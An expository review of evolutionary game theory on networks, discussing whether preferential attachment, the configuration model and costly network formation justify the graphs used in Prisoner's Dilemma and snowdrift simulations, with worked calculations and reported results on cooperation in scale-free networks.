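# Preferential attachment and costly network formation as justifications for the graphs used in evolutionary game simulations

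## Evolutionary games on networks and the need to choose a graph

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play a game with one another and in which strategies that earn more become more common. The biologist John Maynard Smith adapted game theory from economics by interpreting payoffs as reproductive success. Social scientists usually interpret them as income or satisfaction, and assume that people copy those who do well. Much of the field tries to explain why anyone cooperates, that is, bears a cost to benefit somebody else. One proposed answer is that individuals interact repeatedly with the same few neighbours rather than meeting at random. Researchers represent these relations as a graph, with a node for each player and a link between any two players who interact.

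The outcome of an evolutionary game simulation can depend on which graph the researcher chose. Many studies use graphs grown by preferential attachment, a rule under which each new player links to existing players with probability proportional to the number of links they already have. Economists instead derive networks from players who weigh the benefit of each link against its cost. Both procedures produce a graph, but neither is by itself a reason to believe the results obtained on it.

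### The games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward), and if both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If they choose differently, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these values, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector), but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating.

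Simulations seldom vary all four numbers. A common simplification fixes R = 1 and P = S = 0 and leaves T = b, usually between 1 and 2, as the only parameter:

| Payoff to the row player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 1 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = b | P = 0 |

Perc and Szolnoki (2009) point out in *Coevolutionary games* that this is strictly a "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma, because P no longer exceeds S. A player who faces a defector loses nothing by cooperating. The donation game is a stricter version that is equally simple. In it, a cooperator loses c to give the other player b, so that T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The difference matters when we ask where the links came from. In the weak version no payoff is negative, so no link can lower a player's total and nobody has a reason to refuse one. In the donation game, a cooperator would be better off without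 a defecting neighbour.

In the snowdrift game, two people are stuck at opposite ends of a blocked road. Each would rather let the other shovel, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck, so the payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P. The best reply is therefore the opposite of what the other player does, and cooperators do well when they are rare.

The benchmark for both games is a well-mixed population, in which every player is equally likely to meet every other player. This corresponds to a complete graph, which has a link between every pair of players. Suppose a share q of the population cooperates. In the one-parameter Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator earns q per game on average and a defector earns bq. Defectors earn more whenever q is above zero, so they take over. In the snowdrift game, with R = 1 and P = 0, the population settles into a mixture with a share S/(S + T − 1) of cooperators.

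### How a simulation runs

Any other graph replaces chance meetings with a list of partners for each player. The number of links a player has is its degree, and the degree distribution of a graph is the share of players having each degree. The average degree is a much poorer summary. *Different types of networks*, a textbook chapter on programming such simulations, lists several graphs of 100 players whose average degree is about 2. They include the ring, in which every player has two links, and the star, in which one player has 99 links and the others have one each. The player at the centre of the star is an extreme case of a hub, a player whose degree is far above the average. Scale-free networks lie between these extremes, with a few hubs holding many of the links. In these networks, the share of players with degree k is roughly proportional to k^−γ, where γ is typically between 2 and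 3 according to Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*.

The researcher builds the graph, makes a random half of the players cooperators and the rest defectors, and starts the rounds. In each round, every player plays one game along each of its links, using the same strategy towards all its neighbours, and adds up its earnings to get its accumulated payoff. Players then compare themselves with their neighbours and may copy a strategy. In the basic set-up only the strategies change, so the graph is a static network. Roca and colleagues ran 10,000 players for 10,000 rounds, measured the share of cooperators over the last 1,000 rounds, and averaged it over 100 repetitions. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) lets the game on a link change from round to round, but players still sit on the nodes of a graph, accumulate payoffs from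 their neighbours and then imitate.

What remains is the update rule, the rule by which a player decides whether to copy. A popular one, which Santos and Pacheco introduced in 2005, works as follows. Player x picks one of its neighbours, y, at random. If y earned no more than x, nothing happens. If y earned more, x takes over y's strategy with probability

(Py − Px) / (D · max(kx, ky)).

Here Px and Py are the accumulated payoffs of the two players (distinct from the punishment P), and kx and ky are their degrees. D is the gap between the best and worst payoffs in a single game, which is T − S in the Prisoner's Dilemma and T − P in the snowdrift game. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1, since the two players' totals can differ by at most D times the larger number of games.

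Suppose b = 1.5 and x is a defector with two neighbours, another defector and a cooperator y. Player y has eight links, five of them to other cooperators. Player x earns 1.5 from y and nothing from the defector, so Px = 1.5. Player y earns 1 from each of its five cooperating neighbours and nothing from the other three, so Py = 5. If x compares itself with y, it becomes a cooperator with probability (5 − 1.5)/(1.5 × 8), or about 0.29. Dividing each total by the player's degree gives an average payoff of 0.75 for x and 0.625 for y. Player y earns less per link, but x may still copy it because y has more links. A rule that compares accumulated payoffs therefore makes high degree an advantage in itself, and this effect is important on graphs with hubs.

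Other rules are also widely used. Under unconditional imitation, a player copies the neighbour with the highest payoff if that payoff exceeds its own. Under the Fermi rule, player x copies a randomly chosen neighbour y with probability 1/(1 + exp((Px − Py)/K)), where Px and Py are their payoffs and K measures noise, so a player sometimes copies a neighbour who did worse. Under best response, a player chooses the strategy that would give it the highest payoff against its neighbours' current choices, without copying anyone. Whatever their rule, most studies use a single graph for both who plays with whom and who learns from whom. Szabó and Fáth follow this practice but note that one could use two separate graphs. People do watch others they have no dealings with, so even a perfect map of who deals with whom might be the wrong graph for copying.

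### Structure as an explanation of cooperation

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put the one-parameter Prisoner's Dilemma on a square lattice, with each player linked to the eight surrounding cells. Under their update rule, which was stricter than the one worked through above, all players simultaneously adopted the strategy of the highest scorer among themselves and their neighbours. Cooperators survived on the lattice, though they would have died out in a well-mixed population.

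In *Evolutionary Dynamics*, Nowak (2006) calculates when defectors and cooperators spread. A lone defector among cooperators earns 8b and its neighbours earn 7 each, so for any b above 1 all eight of them copy it. The defectors in this block of nine now face one another, so the one in the middle earns 0, the four along the sides earn 3b and the four at the corners earn 5b, while the cooperators just outside earn between 5 and 7. If b is below 6/5, all eight converts go back to cooperating in the next round, leaving only the original defector. A lone cooperator among defectors disappears after one round, but a three-by-three block of cooperators grows as long as b is below 5/3, because the cooperators in the middle of its sides earn 5 and the defectors facing them earn at most 3b. For b between 8/5 and 5/3, clusters of both kinds can grow, and from most starting points the population reaches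 about 30 per cent cooperators, in a pattern that keeps shifting.

None of this requires memory, kinship or punishment. The players are unconditional cooperators and defectors, and their outcomes differ from those in a well-mixed population only because of who is next to whom. Population structure therefore became a candidate explanation of cooperation.

In 2004, however, Hauert and Doebeli put the snowdrift game on a lattice and found less cooperation than in a well-mixed population over most of the range of T. This was surprising because the snowdrift game favours cooperators more than the prisoner's dilemma does. Roca and colleagues traced the conflict to the update rule. Nowak and May had used unconditional imitation, whereas Hauert and Doebeli had used a proportional rule of the kind given above. When Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules, the two games behaved alike under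 each rule. The lattice helped cooperation at low T but not at high T, and the change came at about T = 1.7 with unconditional imitation and about 1.15 with the proportional rule. Noise also weakens the lattice result. Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators go extinct once b exceeds roughly 1.07 on a grid with four neighbours per player, when players update one at a time by the Fermi rule with K = 0.4.

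The 1992 result therefore depends on both the lattice and the copying rule. Under the proportional rule, lattices and random graphs where every node has the same degree make very little difference to the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Graphs with very unequal degrees looked more promising, especially after Santos and Pacheco reported that scale-free networks sustain cooperation, and much of the later work uses them.

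### What it could mean to justify a graph

A lattice has an obvious interpretation because territory and distance limit who can interact with whom, but a scale-free network has no such interpretation, so anyone who uses one should explain the choice. Roca and colleagues concluded that almost every detail of these models affects the outcome, and that anyone who wants to apply them must offer a "sound justification" of the game, the update rule and the main features of the network. Justifying the network can mean three quite different things.

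One way to justify a graph is to show that real people, animals or firms interact along a network like the one in the simulation. This has to be measured, and the answer will vary with the network measured. Szabó and Fáth distinguish networks whose degree distribution has a power-law tail, such as the web, from those where the power law breaks off at some large degree, such as the network of film actors, and those where degrees cluster around a typical value, such as some friendship networks. A scale-free graph may therefore represent links between web pages fairly well but friendships poorly.

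Justifying the choice of graph can also mean showing that players with the interests the game gives them could have formed it. Measurement alone cannot show this. It requires a model in which players make and cut links for reasons, which economists call a network formation game. In the standard simulation, players care about payoffs when they choose a strategy, but they do not choose their neighbours, and the hubs earn payoffs from links that cost them nothing.

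Readers may also ask for robustness, meaning evidence that the result does not depend on the choice of graph, at least within some stated range. This would be the most convenient justification, because if a result held on every plausible graph, it would be much less urgent to know which graph is right. But results are often not robust. *Different types of networks* gives a simple example in which 100 players play a coordination game. Two players get 1 each if they both choose A, 2 each if they both choose B, and 0 if they mismatch. On the complete graph, the population will most likely drift to A, the worse of the two conventions. On a random graph with about two links per player, it will most likely end up at B. Roca and colleagues did find one update rule, best response, under which the choice of graph hardly matters. But under that rule the outcome is close to that of a well-mixed population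 on nearly every graph they tried, so the result is robust only because the network has almost no effect, which doesn't help someone who wants the network to explain cooperation.

A model can reproduce the degrees measured in real networks without explaining why players would hold those links. Szabó and Fáth describe two ways of growing a graph that lead to similar degree distributions. One is preferential attachment. In the other, each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the players at both ends. The second procedure creates a triangle at every step, so in a large graph about half of the pairs of neighbours of a typical player are linked, whereas under preferential attachment that share shrinks towards zero. Degrees alone are therefore not enough to tell which process produced a graph, and players do not choose or earn anything in either process. Szabó and Fáth add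 that in realistic networks the cost of linking and the limited capacity of each node cut off the largest degrees and prevent a scale-free distribution, which suggests that an explanation that includes costs might not lead to the same graph.

A graph can also arise from the players' own choices and still be unrealistic. In a model of costly network formation, for example, self-interested players might build a star, in which one player is linked to everyone else and there are no other links. A star would be a poor representation of a village or a trade association.

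Roca and colleagues mention a hope that would close this gap. Perhaps only some of the conceivable networks matter because the others do not occur, and perhaps the others do not occur because networks evolve along with the games played on them. But even if only some networks occur, the games may not be the reason. Family, geography or the layout of an office can create a network, and people can then play a Prisoner's Dilemma on it even though the game did not help form it. To show that the game shaped the network, one has to let players change their links in response to their payoffs and see which graph results.

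## How preferential attachment and the configuration model build a graph

Preferential attachment adds players to a graph one at a time, and this growth produces unequal degrees. In the configuration model, the researcher supplies the degrees first, and a random procedure then links players to match them. Graphs built in these two ways can therefore have the same degree distribution but differ in who is linked to whom, so some studies of cooperation run the same game on both.

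### Growing a graph

The version that most simulations use comes from the physicists Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999). It begins with a small number of players, m0, and adds one newcomer per step. Each newcomer brings m links (m is at most m0) and attaches them to m different players who are already there. Player i, whose degree is ki, receives a given link with probability

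ki / Σj kj,

which is its own degree divided by the sum of everybody's degrees.

Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 all have links to one another, and player 4 has a single link, to player 1. The degrees are 3, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 8, so a newcomer's first link goes to player 1 with probability 3/8 and to player 4 with probability 1/8. *The structure and function of complex networks* (Newman, 2003) describes a convenient way to program this, which is to keep a list in which each player's number appears once for every link the player has, here 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, and draw an entry at random. If player 5 arrives and links to players 1 and 4, the program adds 1, 4, 5 and 5 to the list. Player 1 now has four of the twelve entries, so its chance of getting the next link has fallen from 3/8 to 1/3 even though its degree has risen, because the newcomer has links too. For the same reason, hubs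 in large networks keep gaining links, but at a slowing rate.

The idea is much older than 1999. *Random walk attachment graphs* (Cannings and Jordan, 2013) traces it to Udny Yule's 1925 mathematical theory of evolution and to a 1955 paper by Herbert Simon, who showed that power laws arise when the amount people get increases with the amount they already have. Derek de Solla Price applied Simon's idea to a network. In 1965 he found power laws in the citations between scientific papers, and in 1976 he explained them by what he called cumulative advantage, in which a paper gains citations at a rate proportional to one plus the number it already has. Without the added one, a paper with no citations would never get any. Price's rule gives a power law with exponent 2 + 1/m, where m is the average number of references in a paper.

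Barabási and Albert, who rediscovered and named preferential attachment, dropped the direction of the links. Newman considers this less realistic, since citations and web links have a direction. It arguably suits games better, because both players joined by a link play and get a payoff. But the player who receives a link then has a stake in it, which a cited author does not have in a citation.

The expected degree of each player follows from a short calculation. Every link adds one to the degrees of two players, so after t steps the degrees sum to about 2mt. The next newcomer brings m links, and player i can expect to gain

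dki/dt = m · ki/(2mt) = ki/(2t).

If player i arrived at step ti with m links, the solution is

ki(t) = m(t/ti)^(1/2).

With m = 2 and a population of 10,000, the expected number of links for the 100th player to arrive is 2 × √(10,000/100) = 20. For the 2,500th it is 4, which is also the average degree, and for a late arrival it is about 2. Three quarters of the players therefore have a below-average expected degree because of when they arrived.

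The degree distribution follows if we pretend for a moment that every player has exactly its expected degree. A player then has fewer than k links if it arrived after step m²t/k². Since arrivals are evenly spaced, the share of players with fewer than k links is about 1 − m²/k². Differentiating with respect to k gives

P(k) = 2m²/k³,

where P(k) is the share of players with degree k. This is a power law with exponent γ = 3, whatever the value of m.

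Players of the same age actually differ a good deal in how many links they have, but assuming they don't has little effect on the result. Newman derives the exact distribution for a large network, 2m(m + 1)/(k(k + 1)(k + 2)), which approaches the simpler formula when m and k are both large. With m = 2, half of the players have exactly two links, and the share with at least k links is 6/(k(k + 1)). In a population of 10,000, about 143 players have 20 links or more and about six have 100 or more. Newman also gives the spread of degrees among players of the same age for m = 1. In that case, the 100th of 10,000 arrivals has 10 links on average, but there is a one in ten chance that it still has only the link it arrived with.

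Barabási and Albert tested whether the model needs both growth and preference. When newcomers choose their targets uniformly at random, the share of players with k links falls off exponentially. *The Magic of Networks Grown by Redirection* (Krapivsky and Redner, 2023) gives exact formulas for the case where each newcomer adds one link. In a population of a million, about one player has exactly 20 links under random choice, compared with more than 400 under preferential attachment. Barabási and Albert also tried preference without growth by adding links within a fixed population. The degrees followed a power law early on, but links kept accumulating, and eventually everyone would be linked to everyone else.

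A power law also requires more than a general tendency for the rich to get richer. Suppose newcomers choose a player of degree k with probability proportional to k^a. Krapivsky and Redner show that only a = 1 gives a power law. If a is below 1, very large hubs become far rarer, and if a is above 1, nearly all links go to a single player. If a exceeds 2, one player can be linked to everybody in a network that grows for ever. Even with a = 1, the exponent γ depends on how attractive players with a single link are. If they are three times as attractive as the rule prescribes, and nobody else's attractiveness changes, γ rises from 3 to 4. If they are three eighths as attractive, γ falls to 2.5. So this process produces a particular scale-free network only if people respond to degree in a very specific way. There is some evidence that they do. Newman cites two studies in which the rate of gaining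 links was roughly proportional to degree, for citations, film actors, scientific co-authors and the Internet.

### What the rule assumes about people

As a description of how people choose partners, preferential attachment assumes that newcomers can tell who has many links and that the players they approach always accept. It also assumes that links cost nothing to make or keep, that they last forever, and that no player leaves. Players already in the network never form new links with one another, so someone who wants more partners can only wait for newcomers.

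Most of these assumptions are harmless for citations. A paper cannot refuse a citation or lose anything by it, and the reference stays in print. As Newman points out, the assumptions are less reasonable for the web, where people add links to old pages and often move or remove existing ones. They are even less reasonable for players of a game, because a hub with 200 links plays 200 games in every round. In the donation game, a cooperating hub would lose c in every round to each defector that attached to it, but the rule makes it accept them all.

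The rule also makes a node's age the main source of inequality in degree. Newman reports that Adamic and Huberman looked for a correlation between the age of websites and their number of links and found none. This does not refute preferential attachment, but it shows that the simple model cannot fully explain the web. Bianconi and Barabási later gave each new node a fixed "fitness" and let its probability of receiving a link depend on fitness times degree, so that a fitter latecomer can overtake older nodes. According to *Random Walk Models of Network Formation and Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (2016), the starting graph can also influence a preferential attachment network in ways that remain detectable however large the network grows.

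Barabási and Albert justified the preference for well-connected nodes by their visibility. New actors tend to get supporting roles alongside established ones, and people who write papers or web pages refer to what they already know. On this view, people come across the well-connected more often and don't need to count links. This is plausible, but the formula is more specific, since it sets the probability of linking to a player equal to that player's degree divided by the sum of all degrees.

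### Whether newcomers need to know the whole network

Miller and Knowles (2016), in *A Minimal Model for the Emergence of Cooperation in Randomly Growing Networks*, object that a newcomer would need global knowledge to follow such a rule. They discuss a variant in which newcomers prefer players with high payoffs. To work out the probabilities, a newcomer must know every player's payoff and the size of the population, and Miller and Knowles think real newcomers are unlikely to know either. They are especially doubtful about the early evolution of life, where organisms may have drifted on currents and met at random. The objection applies equally to a rule based on degree. Saramäki and Kaski, in *Scale-Free Networks Generated By Random Walkers* (2004), had already remarked that people who join a social network or the web rarely know everyone's degree.

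The usual reply is that newcomers can follow the formula without knowing any degrees. Suppose a newcomer picks one of the L links at random and attaches to one of its two ends, also at random. A player with k links is at the end of k of them, so the newcomer reaches it with probability k/(2L), which is exactly preferential attachment. Someone who comes across two people doing business and forms a relationship with one of them behaves roughly this way. The rule described by Szabó and Fáth, under which a newcomer links to both ends of a random link, favours high degrees for the same reason. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of such models, calls this rule perhaps the simplest way to get a scale-free network without writing the preference into the rule.

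Copying can also produce preferential attachment. In the version that Krapivsky and Redner analyse, each newcomer makes one link. It picks a player x at random and, with equal probability, either links to x or copies x by linking to the player that x chose on arriving. In a network of N players, a player with degree k made one of its links on arrival and received the other k − 1 from later arrivals. The newcomer links to this player directly with probability 1/(2N) and by copying with probability (k − 1)/(2N), which add up to k/(2N). The choice is therefore exactly proportional to degree, although the newcomer only has to meet one player and learn of that player's first contact. If newcomers copy with probability r instead of one half, the exponent of the degree distribution is 1 + 1/r, so r = 3/4 gives about 2.3.

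Meeting players through other players does not always produce preferential attachment. In Saramäki and Kaski's model, the newcomer starts at a random player, walks a fixed number of steps along randomly chosen links, and attaches to the player where the walk ends. They argued that this gives preferential attachment for walks of any length, even a single step. In their simulations with a million players, one-step walks and between 2 and 16 links per newcomer, the degrees matched the theoretical curve very well. But Cannings and Jordan proved that the claim is false for one-step walks when each newcomer makes only one link. In that case, the share of players with a single link tends to 1 as the network grows.

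A star of ten players shows the mistake. The centre has 9 of the 18 link ends, so under preferential attachment it gets the next link with probability 1/2. A one-step walk from a random player ends at the centre if it starts at any of the nine outer players, which has probability 9/10. A two-step walk ends at the centre only if it starts there, which has probability 1/10. A player's chance of being reached by a one-step walk depends on its own degree and is higher when its neighbours have few other links, but Saramäki and Kaski had replaced the neighbours' degrees with the average. *Link-Space and Network Analysis* found the same pattern in a simulated network of 100,000 players, where one-step walks favoured hubs more than preferential attachment does and two-step walks favoured them less. A mixture of one-step and two-step walks came close to preferential attachment, and so do very long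 walks.

Addario-Berry, Briend and colleagues (2024) proved in *Random friend trees* that, under the one-step rule, at least one of the two players on every link has a degree that eventually grows in proportion to the population. With preferential attachment and one link per newcomer, the largest degree grows only with the square root of the population.

The reply answers the objection about knowledge, since newcomers can favour hubs without knowing who the hubs are. But it does not show that we should expect the usual scale-free graph wherever people meet friends of friends. Copying a player's first contact leads to a very different graph from befriending one of that player's contacts at random, although the two rules sound alike. Even graphs with the same degrees may differ in other ways. With two links per newcomer, Saramäki and Kaski's one-step rule leaves on average about three quarters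 of the pairs of a player's neighbours linked to each other, far more than preferential attachment does. All these local rules also keep the remaining assumptions that the hub accepts every newcomer and that links cost nothing and last for ever. They explain how a newcomer might come across a hub, but not why either would want the link.

### Drawing a random graph with given degrees

The configuration model starts from a finished graph instead of adding players one at a time. It cuts every link in the middle, so that a player with degree k has k half-links, then joins two half-links at random and repeats until none are left. It can also start from a list of degrees, provided they add up to an even number. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) traces the name to the mathematician Béla Bollobás, who called each complete pairing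 a configuration.

How many links should we expect between two particular players? There are 2L half-links, and any one of them is equally likely to end up with any of the other 2L − 1. Players i and j hold ki and kj half-links, which makes ki·kj possible pairs, so the expected number of links between them is ki·kj/(2L − 1), or about

ki·kj/(2L).

In the example with 10,000 players and an average degree of 4, there are 20,000 links, so 2L = 40,000. The expected number of links between two hubs of degree 200 is 200 × 200/40,000 = 1. It is 0.01 between two players of degree 20, and also between a hub of degree 200 and a player of degree 2. High-degree players are often linked to each other because they hold so many of the half-links, even though no player prefers them. Preferential attachment uses the same arithmetic, since following a random link is k times as likely to lead to a given player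 of degree k as to a given player of degree 1.

The procedure can also join a player to itself, or join the same two players more than once. In an example from Fosdick and colleagues, four players have degrees 2, 2, 1 and 1. There are fifteen ways to pair their six half-links, and only eight avoid both self-links and repeated links. In a game, a self-link would make a player play against itself, and a repeated link would make two players meet twice in every round.

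Self-links and repeated links become rare in large networks if the degrees are not too unequal, but in scale-free networks the degrees are very unequal. In the example, each hub of degree 200 has about half a self-link on average. If the degrees follow the preferential attachment distribution up to a maximum of about 200, the whole graph has on average around five self-links and roughly two dozen repeated links. According to *Critical percolation on scale-free random graphs* (2019), when the distribution is so unequal that the average squared degree has no finite limit, the probability of a graph with no self-links or repeated links tends to zero as the network grows.

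*Generating simple random graphs with prescribed degree distribution* (2015) names two remedies. The researcher can delete self-links and merge repeated ones, but this changes some degrees, mainly those of hubs. The researcher can also discard the graph and start again until a clean one, without self-links or repeated links, appears, but in our example this would take practically forever. Many researchers avoid the problem by swapping links in an existing graph. They pick two links, say u–v and x–y, and replace them with u–x and v–y, which leaves the degrees of all four players unchanged. After enough swaps, the graph is close to a random draw from all the clean graphs with those degrees, as long as the program correctly handles swaps that would create a self-link or a repeated link.

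What survives all this is each player's degree, and with it the total number of links. Clustering, the tendency of a player's neighbours to be linked to each other, mostly disappears. Newman gives its expected value as

C = (z/N) · [(⟨k²⟩ − z)/z²]²,

where z is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ the average squared degree. In an ordinary random graph the factor in square brackets equals 1, so with z = 4 and 10,000 players C is 0.0004. With the unequal degrees of the example it is between 0.002 and 0.003, which is several times as much but still tiny. The exception is a power law with γ below 7/3, for which the formula no longer tends to zero as the network grows. Very unequal degrees can therefore produce noticeable clustering by chance alone.

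Under preferential attachment, each newcomer links only to older players when it joins, which makes neighbours' degrees depend on one another. Random pairing in the configuration model removes these traces of growth, so a player's age makes no difference to its partners once we know its degree. Preferential attachment also joins every newcomer to the existing network, whereas random pairing can link two players of degree 1 to each other and cut them off from everyone else, so that no strategy can reach them from outside. Molloy and Reed found that a single connected part contains a fixed share of even a very large population if the sum of k(k − 2)P(k) over all degrees is positive. Players with one link lower the sum, players with two leave it unchanged, and players with more raise it. If every newcomer brings two links, nobody has fewer than two, so the condition holds easily.

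### A baseline for comparison

Because the configuration model preserves the degrees and randomises the rest, it lets researchers test whether some feature of a network is more than a by-product of its degrees. Such comparisons predate the model. Fosdick and colleagues describe a 1938 study in which Jacob Moreno and Helen Jennings asked 26 girls at a training school in New York State to name three preferred dining partners each. Moreno and Jennings then drew seven charts by hand, with each girl's three choices made at random, and compared the real choices with these. The charts fixed only the number of choices each girl made, whereas the configuration model fixes every player's full degree.

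Newman, Strogatz and Watts, in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* (2001), extended Molloy and Reed's results and compared such graphs with real networks. To model people who belong to groups, they kept the number of groups per person and the number of people per group, but assigned memberships at random. For directors of large American companies, linked if they sit on the same board, the predicted clustering was 0.590 and the actual clustering 0.588. The prediction was 0.084 for film actors, compared with an actual 0.199, and 0.192 for physicists who write papers together, compared with 0.452. The pattern of memberships accounts for the directors' clustering but for less than half of that among actors and physicists. They suggest that scientists may introduce their collaborators to one another. They conclude that the random graph is best treated as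 "a null model—a baseline", and that we learn more from the cases where it fails.

A researcher can make the same comparison for cooperation by running a game on a graph grown by preferential attachment, re-pairing the graph's half-links, and running the game again. If the level of cooperation changes, the degrees alone did not produce the original result, and something in the pattern left by growth must have contributed. If it stays the same, the degrees may be enough to produce it. Either way, the comparison doesn't explain why some players have 200 links and others 2, because the researcher put those numbers in. Newman likewise says that random graphs in general reproduce observed features of networks without helping us understand how the networks acquired them.

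*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) observes that people often take a power law as a sign of preferential attachment, although networks grown this way differ significantly from random graphs with the same kind of degree distribution. The configuration model can produce a scale-free network by random pairing, without nodes arriving over time or preferring well-connected neighbours. The degrees it starts from need not be ones that any player would choose if links were costly.

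## What simulations found on these graphs

Santos and Pacheco (2005), in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation*, ran the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game on graphs grown by preferential attachment, with 10,000 players and an average degree of 4. A random half of the players started as cooperators, and everyone copied by the proportional rule, comparing accumulated payoffs. Santos and Pacheco measured the share of cooperators after 10,000 generations (rounds of play and copying) and averaged 100 runs for each set of payoffs.

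In the one-parameter Prisoner's Dilemma, more than 80 per cent of the players cooperated except at the largest values of b. On ring graphs, where everyone has the same number of links, cooperation collapsed. The same pattern appeared with only 128 players, so the result doesn't depend on a large population.

### Why hubs come to cooperate

Suppose b = 1.5 and a hub has 200 links, half of them to cooperators. The hub earns 150 if it defects and 100 if it cooperates. A neighbour with two links earns at most 3, so it will probably copy the hub's strategy before long. Each time it compares itself with the hub, it copies that strategy with a probability of about one half if the hub defects (150 / (1.5 × 200)) and about one third if the hub cooperates.

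A defecting hub therefore turns its neighbours into defectors, who add nothing to its payoff. When only 20 of them still cooperate, its payoff has fallen to 30. A cooperating hub turns its neighbours into cooperators, and its payoff is 180 once 180 of them cooperate. If the defecting hub compares itself with the cooperating one, it switches to cooperation with probability (180 − 30)/(1.5 × 200), or one half, and its neighbours soon follow if it does.

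That comparison can take a long time to happen, because a hub with 200 neighbours picks any particular one only once in 200 attempts on average. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) followed one population at b = 1.5. The last defecting hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 generations, later than the point at which Santos and Pacheco began measuring. The share of cooperators then rose rapidly as the hub's imitators switched too.

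Hubs are the most likely to cooperate, and players with a moderate number of links are the most likely to defect. Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, explain that players with the fewest links are less likely to defect because some of them have only hubs as neighbours. These players copy a cooperating hub, and defection can then reach them only through a hub.

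A calculation in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs* (Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2009) helps to separate the advantage of having many links from the effect a hub has on its neighbours. It assumes that the same share l of every player's neighbours cooperates, whatever the player's degree and strategy. A player with k links then earns kl by cooperating and bkl by defecting. A defector with k links will therefore copy only cooperators with more than bk links, while a cooperator with k links will copy any defector with more than k/b. At b = 1.5, a defector with 10 links copies only cooperators with more than 15, but a cooperator with 10 links copies defectors with as few as 7.

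So a high degree helps both strategies, but defectors need less of it. Cooperation survives in these equations if all players above some degree start as cooperators, but the equations do not reproduce the level of cooperation that simulations reach from a random start. They do not include the effect that a cooperating hub soon has more cooperating neighbors than a defecting hub does.

### Degrees and growth history

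Santos and Pacheco compared three graphs to separate the effect of unequal degrees from that of growth. The first grew by preferential attachment, the second was a configuration model with the same degrees, and the third grew as newcomers chose their targets uniformly at random, which produces much smaller hubs. Cooperation was highest under preferential attachment, so both the unequal degrees and the growth pattern contributed. When Santos and Pacheco removed the direct links between hubs, cooperation fell notably, but Poncela and colleagues point out that it stayed above the level on graphs where players have similar degrees.

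In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) repeated the comparison for a wide range of games. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0, varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, and used graphs of 10,000 players, both as grown and after randomly swapping links without changing any player's degree. On the randomised graphs, cooperators still did much better than in a well-mixed population, and in the snowdrift game they dominated at every T above 1. But a negative S, which means a cooperator loses something to each defecting neighbour, remained a serious threat to them. On the graphs as grown, cooperators survived at more negative values of S, and defectors disappeared from the snowdrift game.

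The degrees alone therefore explain much of the cooperation when a cooperator loses nothing by being exploited, but less when it does lose something. In that case cooperators need cooperating neighbors, and random links make it harder for them to form groups.

Poncela and colleagues swapped links in the same way in simulations of 4,000 players, and classified each player by whether it always cooperated, always defected or kept switching over 10,000 generations. On the original graphs, the permanent cooperators formed a single connected cluster held together by hubs. On the randomised graphs, they sometimes formed several clusters, and were even rarer than on random graphs with similar degrees. For b between 1.2 and 1.9, most players kept switching, so a population in which half the players cooperate at any moment may have very few who always do.

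Santos and colleagues attribute the advantage of the original graphs to growth, because it links the oldest players, who are also the hubs, to one another. A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, because hubs have about as many links to one another after the swapping. Under preferential attachment, the player who arrives at step tj makes about ki/(2tj) links to player i, where ki is i's degree at that moment. Since ki is about m(tj/ti)^(1/2), this equals m/(2√(ti·tj)). Random pairing gives ki·kj/(2L) with the final degrees, which comes to the same expression. This agrees with Assenza and colleagues' finding that in grown graphs the average degree of a player's neighbours hardly depends on the player's own degree.

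The difference is clearer among the players with the fewest links. If every newcomer brings two links, two players of degree 2 can never be neighbours (except perhaps among the founders), because the older one would have gained a third link. Players of degree 2 make up half the population and hold a quarter of all link ends, so after the ends are paired at random, about a quarter of these players' links lead to one another. Hubs then have less influence over them. The simulations do not show how much of the fall in cooperation comes from this.

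Direct links between hubs may also hinder cooperation in other models. Scientific American's *How Can We Promote Cooperation in an Uncooperative Society?* describes work in which cooperation falters on structures including stars and "rich clubs".

Clustering can also change the outcome, even if the degrees stay the same. Assenza and colleagues modified preferential attachment so that each newcomer chose its first partner as usual, then chose each further partner from the first one's neighbours with probability p. Raising p adds triangles without changing the degree distribution, and in graphs of 5,000 players it raised average clustering from about 0 to 0.65.

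At the highest clustering, nearly everyone cooperated up to b = 2, whereas without clustering cooperation declined steadily as b rose. If a hub briefly defects, two of its neighbors who are linked to each other still earn something from that link, so they have less reason to defect too. Assenza and colleagues note that the result agrees with *Graph topology plays a determinant role in the evolution of cooperation* (Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco, 2006), which studied highly clustered scale-free graphs.

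Above b = 2, however, cooperation on the clustered graphs fell from a high level to zero by about b = 2.5, while on the unclustered graphs it fell more gradually. Without clustering, defectors take over nodes of low and middling degree first and reach the hubs last, whereas with strong clustering they spread through nodes of all degrees at about the same time. When b is above 2, a pair who took turns exploiting each other would earn more than a pair who both cooperated, so the game is no longer the usual Prisoner's Dilemma.

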